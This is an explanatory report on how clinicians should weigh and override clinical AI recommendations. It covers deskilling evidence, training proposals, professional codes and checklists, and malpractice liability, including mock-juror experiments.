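Psychologists have produced mis-skilling in the laboratory. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simulated diagnostic task with help from a biased AI. People kept making the AI's errors when they later worked without it.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice as evidence of mis-skilling, but they were mis-skilled only if they would make the same mistake again without the advice. A clinician who has learned to make the same errors as the tool will agree with it whenever it makes them, so asking for the clinician's opinion before showing the tool's advice won't help catch those errors.

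In the first of three newer experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*) used an invented disease and asked 175 university students, rather than clinicians, to judge whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. People can do this well without help. Medical trainees face harder tasks, so they might absorb more of a tool's errors, but they also have supervisors who can correct them.

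### What doctors expect

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss, particularly those with ten years or less in practice. The American College of Physicians shares the concern.

The survey measured how many doctors worry about losing skills, not how many have lost them. Only 17% of respondents used AI for diagnosis, so most can't have been reporting that using it had made them worse at diagnosis. Younger doctors may be more worried because they expect to work with AI for longer. Doctors could also be less worried than they should be, since a doctor who always uses the tool has no chance to notice that they have become worse at working without it.

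### Does training help?

Proposals for training mostly combine practice without the tool with practice at catching its errors. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School wants students to show that they can reason independently, then practise finding and correcting AI errors, and only later learn to work with AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. For qualified staff, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

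*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* also proposes simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and that clinicians stop and think whenever the AI conflicts with what they see at the bedside. In a sepsis simulation, a trainee might have to notice that the patient has a dialysis catheter before following an alert to give fluids.

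The evidence that such training helps clinicians override wrong recommendations is weak. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors still misled the doctors after a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

A trial of 45 first-year ultrasound residents in China came closer to testing the effect of practice at correcting AI. According to *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, residents who studied with ChatGPT and spent an hour a week evaluating and correcting its answers with a senior doctor did better than those who used ChatGPT alone and those who used textbooks and medical websites. The benefit may have come from correcting the answers or from the time with a senior doctor. The trial compared ways of learning ultrasound, so it doesn't show that the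 residents became better at rejecting bad advice while still accepting good advice.

A warning is easier to deliver than a course. In Vicente and Matute's newer experiments, participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias participants picked up, but people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Because the task was easy, participants could have improved just by following the AI less.

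If the tool works, patients may get worse care while clinicians practise without it. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 with the software on than with it off, although that gap could be chance. Practising on simulations or old images with known diagnoses would avoid experimenting on current patients. It would also let a hospital measure how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones each clinician rejects, which a course certificate doesn't show.

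### Which skills does overriding need?

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend more to other things. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure where doctors directed their attention, so it can't confirm that this shift happened.

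The usual precedent for this worry is the calculator. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people in the 1960s feared calculators would destroy pupils' basic mathematics, and that schools adapted. It adds that the comparison may not hold for AI, which increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation. Calculators also hardly ever get a sum wrong, so people don't need the skill to overrule them. A clinician can safely forget how to add up a risk score by hand, but still has to recognise when one of the inputs is wrong.

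A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to recognise normal tissue to reject a false marking, but the software has already shown them where to look. Catching a growth that the software missed takes a different skill, searching the bowel without a prompt. The Polish detection rates depend on both skills, and they leave out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues agree that deskilling could be worse for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

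According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, however, cite a different study in which heavy automation weakened manual flying. If Casner and colleagues' findings carry over to medicine, an endoscopist could still handle the camera well while getting worse at noticing that the software had failed.

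The strongest reasons to override a tool usually come from facts it doesn't have, such as the dialysis catheter or the benign biopsy two months ago. Image-reading software doesn't examine patients or ask about their history, so clinicians who use it have no obvious reason to get worse at either. An endocrinologist who becomes slightly worse at reading ultrasounds will catch fewer of the software's mistakes, but can still find out about the earlier biopsy. The skill of finding such facts is more at risk from tools that interview patients and summarise their records, because clinicians who rely on them may stop asking.

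## Do codes of ethics or checklists say when to use a tool and when not to?

In a position paper published at the end of August 2026, the American College of Physicians (ACP), a US organisation for specialists in internal medicine, treats deskilling as an ethical problem as well as a training problem. The ACP takes this view because patients come to harm when a tool errs and their doctor can no longer catch the mistake, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). The paper counts 200 existing sets of AI ethics guidelines and 17 consensus statements worldwide, according to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026).

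In a disagreement such as the thyroid case, most of the major codes settle who decides about the biopsy. They offer little guidance on how to decide, including what to check, how much weight to give the flag, and how likely cancer has to be before a biopsy is worthwhile.

### Codes that settle who decides

Of the four positions in the ACP's paper, the third is closest to the thyroid case. When physicians use AI to support a decision, that use should "respect and promote — not replace" their independent judgement. So the decision is the endocrinologist's, but they have already made an independent judgement and now need to know whether the flag should change it. The ACP presumably wants doctors to think for themselves before they accept a recommendation. It can't mean that AI output should never affect their judgement, because it cites mammography and skin cancer as areas where AI improves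 accuracy. Thinking independently first is sensible advice, but it leaves the endocrinologist to work out how much the flag should count.

The ACP is more specific on related questions. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the ACP wants doctors to lean towards telling patients about AI. Doctors should also be able to explain whether a tool applies to a given patient, as they already do with clinical trial results. And they shouldn't withhold AI from particular groups for fear of bias, because that could make the model perform even worse for those patients. This is one of the few warnings in these documents against relying on AI too little.

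The American Medical Association (AMA) had no separate ethical guidance on AI as of November 2024. Its board wrote in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* that the general Code of Medical Ethics applies, and derived from it a duty to tell patients about tools that influence treatment recommendations. The AMA has also applied the Code's opinion on innovation to AI, but that opinion is mainly for physicians who design and introduce new technology. An endocrinologist whose hospital bought software that flags patients should therefore tell the patient about a flag, but still has to work out what to recommend.

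In June 2026, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates adopted new policies that call for AI to assist physicians and not to make decisions autonomously (AMA, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will promote tools that give physicians enough information to decide, which may include the tools' data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. This policy is the most useful one for a doctor who disagrees with a tool, because the doctor would have good reason to hesitate if an LLM recommended a drug but marked the evidence as weak. However, the AMA still has to develop the standards with specialty societies, regulators and developers.

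The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, is stricter about who decides. Its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects a patient's care. The statement also says that clinicians and patients should be able to override AI "when appropriate", but it doesn't define that phrase.

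A rule about who decides can still affect what happens to a patient. In the Nevada sepsis case, a physician stepped in only after the nurse, Adam Hart, had objected to giving fluids. Under the World Medical Association's rule, a physician would have had to review the flag first. That might have protected this patient, but it could also delay treatment for patients who do have sepsis. The rule would also give a nurse who noticed a dialysis catheter a claim to be consulted, but no authority to decide.

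In its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the World Health Organization also says that people should stay in control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override AI. The guidance's six principles are too general for a clinician to use in deciding when to do so.

In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI but says it "can't tell" them what to do in individual situations. The GMC expects them to work within their competence, raise concerns about unsafe technology and report incidents involving software. These duties help when a tool is generally dangerous, but they don't help a doctor decide whether to follow a single doubtful flag from a tool that usually works.

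In interviews for the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, many doctors who used AI felt confident about overriding a system. Some wondered whether this would change as systems became more sophisticated, and looked to regulators for further guidance. Many were also unsure which of their tools counted as AI, which would make it hard to follow any rule written for AI.

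The Medical Council of New Zealand asks for more than the GMC does. Its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) says doctors should check the accuracy of AI output, as far as is reasonably practicable, and confirm that it suits the individual patient. They should also record why they didn't follow a recommendation if this has significant implications for care. An endocrinologist who declined the biopsy would therefore have to write down a reason, while one who accepted the flag would normally have to note only that AI had influenced the decision. On a busy day, this could make accepting the flag slightly more attractive.

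Malaysia's medical regulator issued more than ten pages of guidance on AI in January 2025. According to MIMS's *AI in healthcare*, it is one of the few regulators to have done so, and its guidance stresses that doctors should understand the technology well enough to explain decisions to patients.

The guidance for nurses is much the same as for doctors. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement, *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, treats technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill, and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails. By that standard, Hart would have been accountable for giving the fluids even though a senior colleague had told him to follow the protocol. Being accountable for decisions they lack the authority to change puts nurses in a difficult position, which may help explain why only 38%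 of nurses in the Black Book poll felt safe overriding AI.

### Deciding whether to consult a tool

Professional bodies are more concrete about whether to use a tool at all. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written with physicians from its group of 21 specialty societies, covers a tool's purpose, training data, risks, performance and fit with clinical work. The guide advises dermatologists, for example, to check whether skin cancer software works on the scalp, hands and mucosa. It advises emergency doctors to favour sensitivity in a triage tool, even if that means more false alarms. It also advises doctors to be wary of a single headline accuracy figure, and to find out whether the developers confirmed diagnoses by biopsy or by asking a panel of experts.

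An endocrinologist who had these answers could interpret the flag much better. But the AMA states that it does not define appropriate risk-taking for any clinical setting, so it leaves open how suspicious a finding must be to justify a biopsy.

The Medical Council of New Zealand restricts AI to work in which the doctor is already skilled and can interpret the output accurately. Read strictly, this would stop a family doctor from using melanoma software to make up for a lack of dermatology training. The restriction protects patients from errors that the doctor couldn't catch. But Liu and colleagues' review found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones, so the restriction may also rule out some of the most helpful uses.

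Réa-Neto and Vieira suggest that intensive care doctors consult LLMs when the diagnosis is uncertain, the case is complex or the patient has deteriorated unexpectedly, but not for routine decisions. This seems a reasonable way to save time, but it means doctors would use LLMs most when the answers are probably hardest to check.

### Toolkits and checklists

In August 2026, the American Medical Association announced four online courses on the ethical use of AI, which it developed with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation and the Health AI Partnership. One is a general toolkit for evaluating, introducing and monitoring AI, and another uses realistic clinical scenarios. The other two are decision simulators. In one, physicians use a model that predicts a patient's risk of death, and practise explaining the risk, looking for bias and deciding how far to rely on the prediction. The other covers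 software that drafts notes from conversations with patients.

The mortality simulator may be the closest any of these organisations has come to teaching clinicians when to override a tool. But the AMA's announcement includes no results on whether physicians who complete it become better at spotting bad predictions.

In October 2025, Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing complaints and legal claims, published two checklists in its *Artificial Intelligence*, INFORMED for the decision and RECORDS for the notes. Under INFORMED, the clinician should compare the AI output with the patient's symptoms, history and test results, and note how any second opinion affected the decision. The clinician must also give a reason whether they accept or override a recommendation. This removes the imbalance in the New Zealand guidance but means more writing.

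Another, less realistic step in INFORMED is for clinicians to understand how the AI system reached its conclusion. An endocrinologist usually can't find out why thyroid software graded a nodule as suspicious, so this step would rule out many image-reading tools, including accurate ones. Medical Protection also presents INFORMED as a way to reduce automation bias, but cites no trial showing that it does.

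Réa-Neto and Vieira propose nine principles for using AI at the bedside in intensive care, which come closer to a procedure. In shortened form, they are:

1. Form your own view of the problem before consulting AI about a high-risk decision.
2. Ask for several possible diagnoses instead of one.
3. Don't treat agreement with an LLM as independent confirmation.
4. Ask about uncertainty, assumptions and missing data, but don't trust an LLM's stated confidence.
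5. Reject output that is physiologically implausible, ignores a critical missing fact or conflicts with bedside findings.
6. Check treatment recommendations against reliable sources.
7. Resolve disagreements yourself, document them, and go back to them with the team when the stakes are high.
8. Record that a person made the final decision.
9. Keep identifiable patient data out of unapproved tools.

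Réa-Neto and Vieira call this a proposed framework, not a validated protocol. Everett and colleagues' trial can't show whether the first principle helps doctors reject wrong advice, because it didn't deliberately include any. The third principle has better support, because a clinician and an LLM that work from the same record can both repeat its mistakes.

Their worked example is a 74-year-old woman on a ventilator with COVID-19 pneumonia, whose oxygen level falls and doesn't recover. Her doctors suspect a blood clot in the lung. An LLM suggests rarer possibilities, including air or tumour fragments in the blood vessels. The doctors look for facts that would support these, but nobody has recently handled a central venous catheter, which could have let air in, and she has no known cancer. The doctors keep to their plan to give an anticoagulant, and note that the LLM's agreement about the clot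 was not independent confirmation.

The example shows a good way to use an LLM's suggestions, but it isn't a hard test of the principles, because the suggestions added possibilities and never contradicted the doctors' leading diagnosis.

All these documents leave the final decision with a clinician, but they differ in what else they add and in how well established they are.

| Document | What it adds on how to decide | Status |
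|---|---|---|
| ACP position paper | Judge independently, and ask whether the tool applies to this patient | The ACP's Board of Regents approved it in April 2026 |
| World Medical Association statement | Override "when appropriate" | The association's general assembly adopted it in October 2025 |
| General Medical Council advice | Apply the ordinary professional standards | Current advice from a regulator |
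| Medical Council of New Zealand guidance | Check accuracy and fit, and record important departures | Current guidance from a regulator |
| American Medical Association simulators | Practise on realistic cases | Available since August 2026, with no results announced |
| Medical Protection checklists | Compare the output with other findings, and give reasons either way | Published in October 2025, with no trial reported |
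| Réa-Neto and Vieira's principles | Form a view first, and reject output on any of three grounds | Proposed, and awaiting a test |

### The thyroid flag under the nine principles

The endocrinologist has already followed the first principle by examining the nodule and judging it to be a cyst. The second doesn't fit, because an image reader gives a grade and not a list of diagnoses, and the third applies only when the clinician and the tool agree. The fourth is more useful because it should lead the endocrinologist to ask how well the software detects cancers that look benign to a doctor, though the manufacturer probably doesn't know. In the earlier example, this detection rate determined whether the chance of cancer after a flag was 8.5% or 12%, below or above the 10% threshold.

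The fifth principle gives a clear answer when the software has missed a critical fact. If a colleague biopsied the nodule two months ago and found it benign, for example, the endocrinologist can reject the flag. Without a fact like that, the endocrinologist could still say that the flag conflicts with bedside findings, because the nodule looked like a cyst on the ultrasound. But the endocrinologist could give this reason whenever they disagree with a flag. Someone who applied the principle literally would decline the biopsy at 12% as readily as at 8.5%.

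The principle should work better in intensive care, where a bedside finding is often evidence the LLM hasn't received, such as a heart scan. The endocrinologist's impression, by contrast, comes from the same image that the software analysed.

The sixth principle suggests checking a guideline, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Thyroid guidelines generally advise against biopsying a purely cystic nodule, but the endocrinologist must first decide whether the nodule is purely cystic. Under the remaining principles, the endocrinologist makes the decision, considers the patient's wishes, records the disagreement and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. The discussion could help a great deal if a colleague examines the nodule without knowing what the software found.

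A clinician who follows the nine principles could document a decision well and still make the wrong one, because the principles don't include a step for comparing the updated chance of disease with the action threshold. Réa-Neto and Vieira explain such thresholds earlier in their paper, so they could easily add this step. They might then use the fifth principle to tell clinicians to decline a recommendation if the chance of disease is still below the threshold after allowing for the tool's output.

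### Caregivers outside medicine and nursing

ASHA, the professional association for speech-language pathologists and audiologists in the US, gives advice on AI that is mostly about paperwork. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations* tells clinicians to read a tool's terms of use, learn its limitations, check that AI-written text includes everything relevant, and correct any errors. The two examples are a template for reports on balance tests and a handout for families about reading disorders.

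A harder case would be an AI tool that recommends letting a stroke patient drink ordinary liquids again, when the speech-language pathologist has just heard the patient cough while swallowing water. ASHA's steps would help the pathologist word the report but not decide whether to follow the recommendation. The cough is a strong reason to override the tool if it had no information about the cough, and a weaker one if someone had already entered it.

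A statement from the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacists in Great Britain, holds them personally accountable for their decisions and requires them to use professional judgement, according to Pharmacy Business. In the World Health Professions Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement* (2025), dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists jointly insist that AI must support health professionals. AONL's *NAM releases AI code of conduct for health-care* reports that the US National Academy of Medicine wants people to apply its code at every level "from the bedside to the boardroom". Such aims are too broad to determine whether a pharmacist should dismiss a particular warning about a drug interaction.

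Care workers who help people at home or in care homes often have no professional regulator, and in England they don't have to register with one. In 2024, a University of Oxford project produced a statement on generative AI in adult social care that defines responsible use by values such as dignity, independence and choice. A care worker who agrees with these values may still not know what to do when an app rates a resident as low-risk but the resident seems unwell.

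Family carers have even less guidance, because no code of ethics is written for a woman who asks a chatbot about her husband's asthma. If it told her that he could wait a day or two to see a doctor, as ChatGPT Health usually did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma case, she would need to know to ignore it and get emergency help.

Part of a rule for care workers and families may be fairly easy to write, because they are usually deciding whether to call someone more qualified. Suppose missing a serious illness is 50 times as bad as making a needless call. A carer should then call whenever the chance of serious illness is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a carer thinks the chance is 20%, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives an all-clear, the chance falls to about 3%. That is still above the threshold, so the carer should call anyway.

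If the carer had started at 5%, the same all-clear would have lowered the chance to about 0.7%, and staying at home would be reasonable. So "never let a chatbot talk you out of calling for help" is too strong as a general rule, but it would be good advice for a short list of danger signs, such as a rescue inhaler that doesn't work. Health services already publish such lists for patients, and could add that anyone with one of these signs should call for help even if an AI tool gives the all-clear.

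### Is the field too young, or is judgement impossible to write down?

One explanation for the lack of a rule is that clinical AI is new. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and regulators have seen few disputes on which to base detailed guidance. The GMC received six AI-related complaints in the first half of 2026. The UK's nursing regulator received its first four AI-related referrals in 2025 and one more in 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. Tools also change quickly. A hospital with a rule for the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have had to rewrite it for the second.

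But clinical AI is older than this suggests. The American Medical Association notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared algorithm-based devices since 1995. Organisations have also had time to produce 200 sets of guidelines. Epocrates describes an emerging consensus on broad values such as transparency and fairness, but not on what those values require in the exam room. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) also refers to a lack of consensus on privacy, disclosure and fairness. The GMC doesn't appear to be waiting for the field to mature, since it describes its guidance as a high-level framework that will apply "both now and in the future".

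The other explanation is that nobody can reduce clinical judgement to rules. This is convincing for Meehl's "broken legs", because nobody can list them all in advance. A rule that covered previous biopsies and dialysis catheters would still miss a patient who was unusual in some other way. Rules also have to allow for differences in what patients want, since some fear surgery more than a slow-growing tumour.

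In the experiments that Dawes and colleagues describe, results got worse when people could depart from a formula whenever they saw fit. Telling clinicians to use their judgement may therefore lead to too many overrides, at least when they have no information that the tool lacks.

Much of the thyroid decision can also be written down. The endocrinologist should biopsy if the chance of cancer, after allowing for the software's flag, is above the threshold for this patient. The rule is hard to use because nobody has measured how the software performs on nodules that look benign to a doctor, but hospitals could collect that data. The endocrinologist would still need to discuss the patient's preferences, and the rule can include that step.

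### What surgical checklists achieved

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is evidence that a written procedure can reduce harm to patients. The surgical team goes through its 19 items before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it at hospitals in eight cities around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

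Later results were less impressive. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. One possible reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly. A requirement to record a reason for accepting every AI recommendation could easily fail in the same way, with clinicians pasting the same sentence into each note.

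Surgery was already an old field when the checklist appeared, so youth is not the only reason a profession may lack a useful one. The surgical team uses the checklist to confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies, and to count the instruments and sponges. It doesn't cover the hardest judgements, such as whether to operate. The results from the eight cities therefore suggest that checklists can stop people from forgetting steps they already know to be right, but they are not evidence that clinicians could use one to decide whether to biopsy a nodule.

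A similar checklist for AI could cover the failures that clinicians are able to catch:

- Does this scan or record belong to this patient?
- Are the test results that the tool needs back yet?
- What exactly does the score predict?
- Does the patient have a condition that would make the recommended treatment dangerous?

The last question might have led the charge nurse in Nevada to find the catheter before telling anyone to give fluids. Each question has a fairly definite answer, and a nurse or care worker could ask it as well as a doctor could.

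There seems to be no published trial of a checklist for deciding when to override AI. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the checklist, giving them both right and wrong recommendations, and reporting separately how often they accepted each.

Under a standard that is now widely shared, clinicians keep the decision, check the tool's output against the patient and, in some countries, record important departures from it. Forming a view before looking at the tool's answer has been proposed but is not yet part of that standard. There is also no accepted standard for deciding whether to follow the tool when the clinician disagrees with it. Two endocrinologists could see the same nodule and the same flag from the tool, follow the GMC's guidance carefully and still reach opposite decisions about the biopsy.

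## Who is blamed when a clinician follows or overrides the tool?

If one of those two endocrinologists misses a cancer, the patient may sue for negligence. To win, the patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Showing that the doctor was wrong isn't enough, because careful doctors miss cancers too.

In the United States, the standard of care is roughly what a reasonably careful physician in the same specialty would have done in the same situation, though details vary by state. If a case reaches trial, a jury usually decides it after hearing from medical experts. In England, a judge decides without a jury. Under the Bolam test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision. A later case, Bolitho, added that the supporting opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny.

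Neither country has a special test for AI advice. US cases still depend on what a reasonable physician would have done, whether or not the physician used AI, according to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* A doctor who spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board gives a similar account in KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026). The panels looked at what the physician knew, what the notes recorded and what a prudent physician would have done, and did not ask about the software's terms of service.

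### The four results in court

The patient has little to sue over if the endocrinologist follows a correct flag or overrides a wrong one. A patient who had a complication from the biopsy might still complain that nobody had explained the risks. In England, the 2015 Montgomery ruling requires doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would want to know. US states have their own consent rules. In *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, Anand and Sinha (2026) argue that families should also hear what an AI tool does, how accurate it is and where it is known to fail.

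The endocrinologist probably runs the greatest legal risk by overriding a correct flag, because the patient's lawyer can point to the warning on the screen. A US jury would have to decide whether a reasonable endocrinologist could have declined the biopsy anyway. In England, the defence would need to show that a responsible body of endocrinologists would have declined it, for logical reasons. In either country, evidence that the nodule looked purely cystic would help the doctor, because guidelines advise against biopsying such nodules. The patient would also have to prove that the delay caused harm, which may be difficult with a slow-growing thyroid cancer.

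Following a wrong flag leads to a needless biopsy, which usually does little harm. At a 12% chance of cancer, ordering the biopsy was also the right decision. Wrong advice is more dangerous when it is an all-clear or a recommendation to treat. If Adam Hart had given fluids to the woman with the dialysis catheter and she had died, the sepsis alert would not by itself have been a defence. Anand and Sinha consider it a breach of duty to accept an implausible output uncritically.

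The patient could also sue the developer. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, although the law is unsettled on whether software alone counts as a product. US product liability law varies by state. In both countries the patient must show that the defect caused the harm, and the developer can argue that a doctor made the decision. If the treatment took place in an NHS hospital, the doctor's employer normally defends a negligence claim and pays any damages, but the General Medical Council may still investigate the doctor.

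In theory, both countries' legal tests favour usual practice over the tool. A doctor who rejects an unusual AI suggestion and does what most colleagues would do is fairly safe from liability, even if the suggestion was right, and safer than one who follows it and harms the patient. This may change because the standard of care could come to include AI, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). Anand and Sinha expect that failing to use a tool may become negligent once the tool has proved superior and been officially endorsed.

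US physicians may also have duties under anti-discrimination law. In its AI principles, the American Medical Association (AMA) describes a federal rule that requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. It is unclear what this would involve at the bedside, because a doctor usually can't detect a bias that shows up only in averages across many patients.

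### What mock jurors decided

Jurors don't necessarily share the law's preference for usual practice. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. Cheng and Shroff (2025) summarise the results in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

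| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of its all-clears were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Cheng and Shroff give the first two brain-bleed figures in the opposite order at one point, but the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

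The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had caught the problem than when it had missed it. The difference was 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI also missed the problem, jurors were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used. So a doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear can't count on jurors to excuse the mistake.

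Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they knew that only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong. They may have reasoned that an abnormality missed by such a reliable tool must have been hard to see. In the fifth version, the AI flagged the abnormality, and learning that half of its flags were false alarms also made jurors less likely to side with the patient.

That last figure means that half of the flags are correct, so a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed before anyone considers the radiologist's own reading. That is a much stronger warning than the thyroid flag, which raised the chance of cancer to only 12% and still justified a biopsy. The jurors may have mistaken the 50% error rate for proof that the tool was useless.

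The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In this study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who had a brain scan after sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

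In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the flag. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist read it twice. Jurors were therefore about 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, somewhat less than the "almost 50%" in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

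The second reading didn't help this patient, so jurors were apparently judging how careful the radiologist had been, as the law requires. But the two versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the first one came before the flag, so jurors may have given credit for the extra effort or for the independent opinion. A hospital would want to know which, because briefly noting a first impression takes less time than a second full reading. Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's output may help legally, though its effects on accuracy are uncertain.

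### What mock juries can't predict

These percentages don't measure a radiologist's chances of losing a case, because the participants only read a short description and answered one question. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive legal instructions and deliberate together. They may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm and how much to award the patient. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, as Penn State acknowledges. The findings could still affect settlements, since lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. The findings are much weaker evidence about England, where a judge would decide.

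The experiments also covered only patients whose disease the radiologist had missed. They didn't test how jurors treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed the patient with an unnecessary procedure, or a nurse who gave a dangerous treatment because of an alert.

Real lawsuits are also a biased sample of decisions, because patients sue after bad outcomes. In the earlier 8.5% example, each of the 18 patients with cancer could show a jury that the doctor overrode the tool's flag, while the 194 who avoided a needless biopsy have no reason to sue. If the hospital had measured the tool's false alarm rate, that rate would be important evidence for the defence.

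### The few real cases

Few legal precedents address how AI affects malpractice in fields such as radiology, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. One is a wrongful death case about software that screens for heart abnormalities, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. The court did not hold the developer liable, because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors, Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

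The decision matters because any developer can put a similar sentence in its licence. Patients don't negotiate these licences and rarely see them. The former Texas reviewer warns that such disclaimers can also hurt physicians, who have agreed in writing that the judgement was theirs alone. But the reason the developer escaped liability doesn't show that a doctor who relied on the software was negligent, and a ruling in Alabama doesn't bind courts in other states.

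Other courts may be more willing to hold developers responsible. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Sermo quotes an expert who can find no doctrine or precedent for holding the developer responsible when AI recommendations affect patient care. Both could be right if Hilbert was describing AI in general, where there have been more lawsuits. Whether developers of medical AI are responsible is still unsettled in most of the country.

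State medical boards, which can discipline doctors but not software companies, also focus on the physician. When their national federation issued guidance on AI, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected, saying liability should be shared, according to Law360. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI poorly should bear some of the liability.

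The public also seems to blame physicians most. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers noted in JAMA Health Forum that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that responsibility shifts unduly to the person operating the technology because that person appears to control it.

### What the AMA wants

In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey of physicians, clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI tools and increase use of the tools, according to the AMA's announcement of the results. The AMA published two frameworks in October 2026 and adopted a policy on liability in November.

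The first framework, released on 13 October, is non-binding and covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks themselves. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

These criteria would also work reasonably well for the thyroid flag. The endocrinologist controls the biopsy, the hospital chose the software, and the manufacturer is best placed to find out how often the software misses cancers that look benign. All three could therefore share the blame for a missed cancer. A nurse whose hospital expects staff to follow an alert has less authority than a doctor who could have overruled it, and should bear less of the blame.

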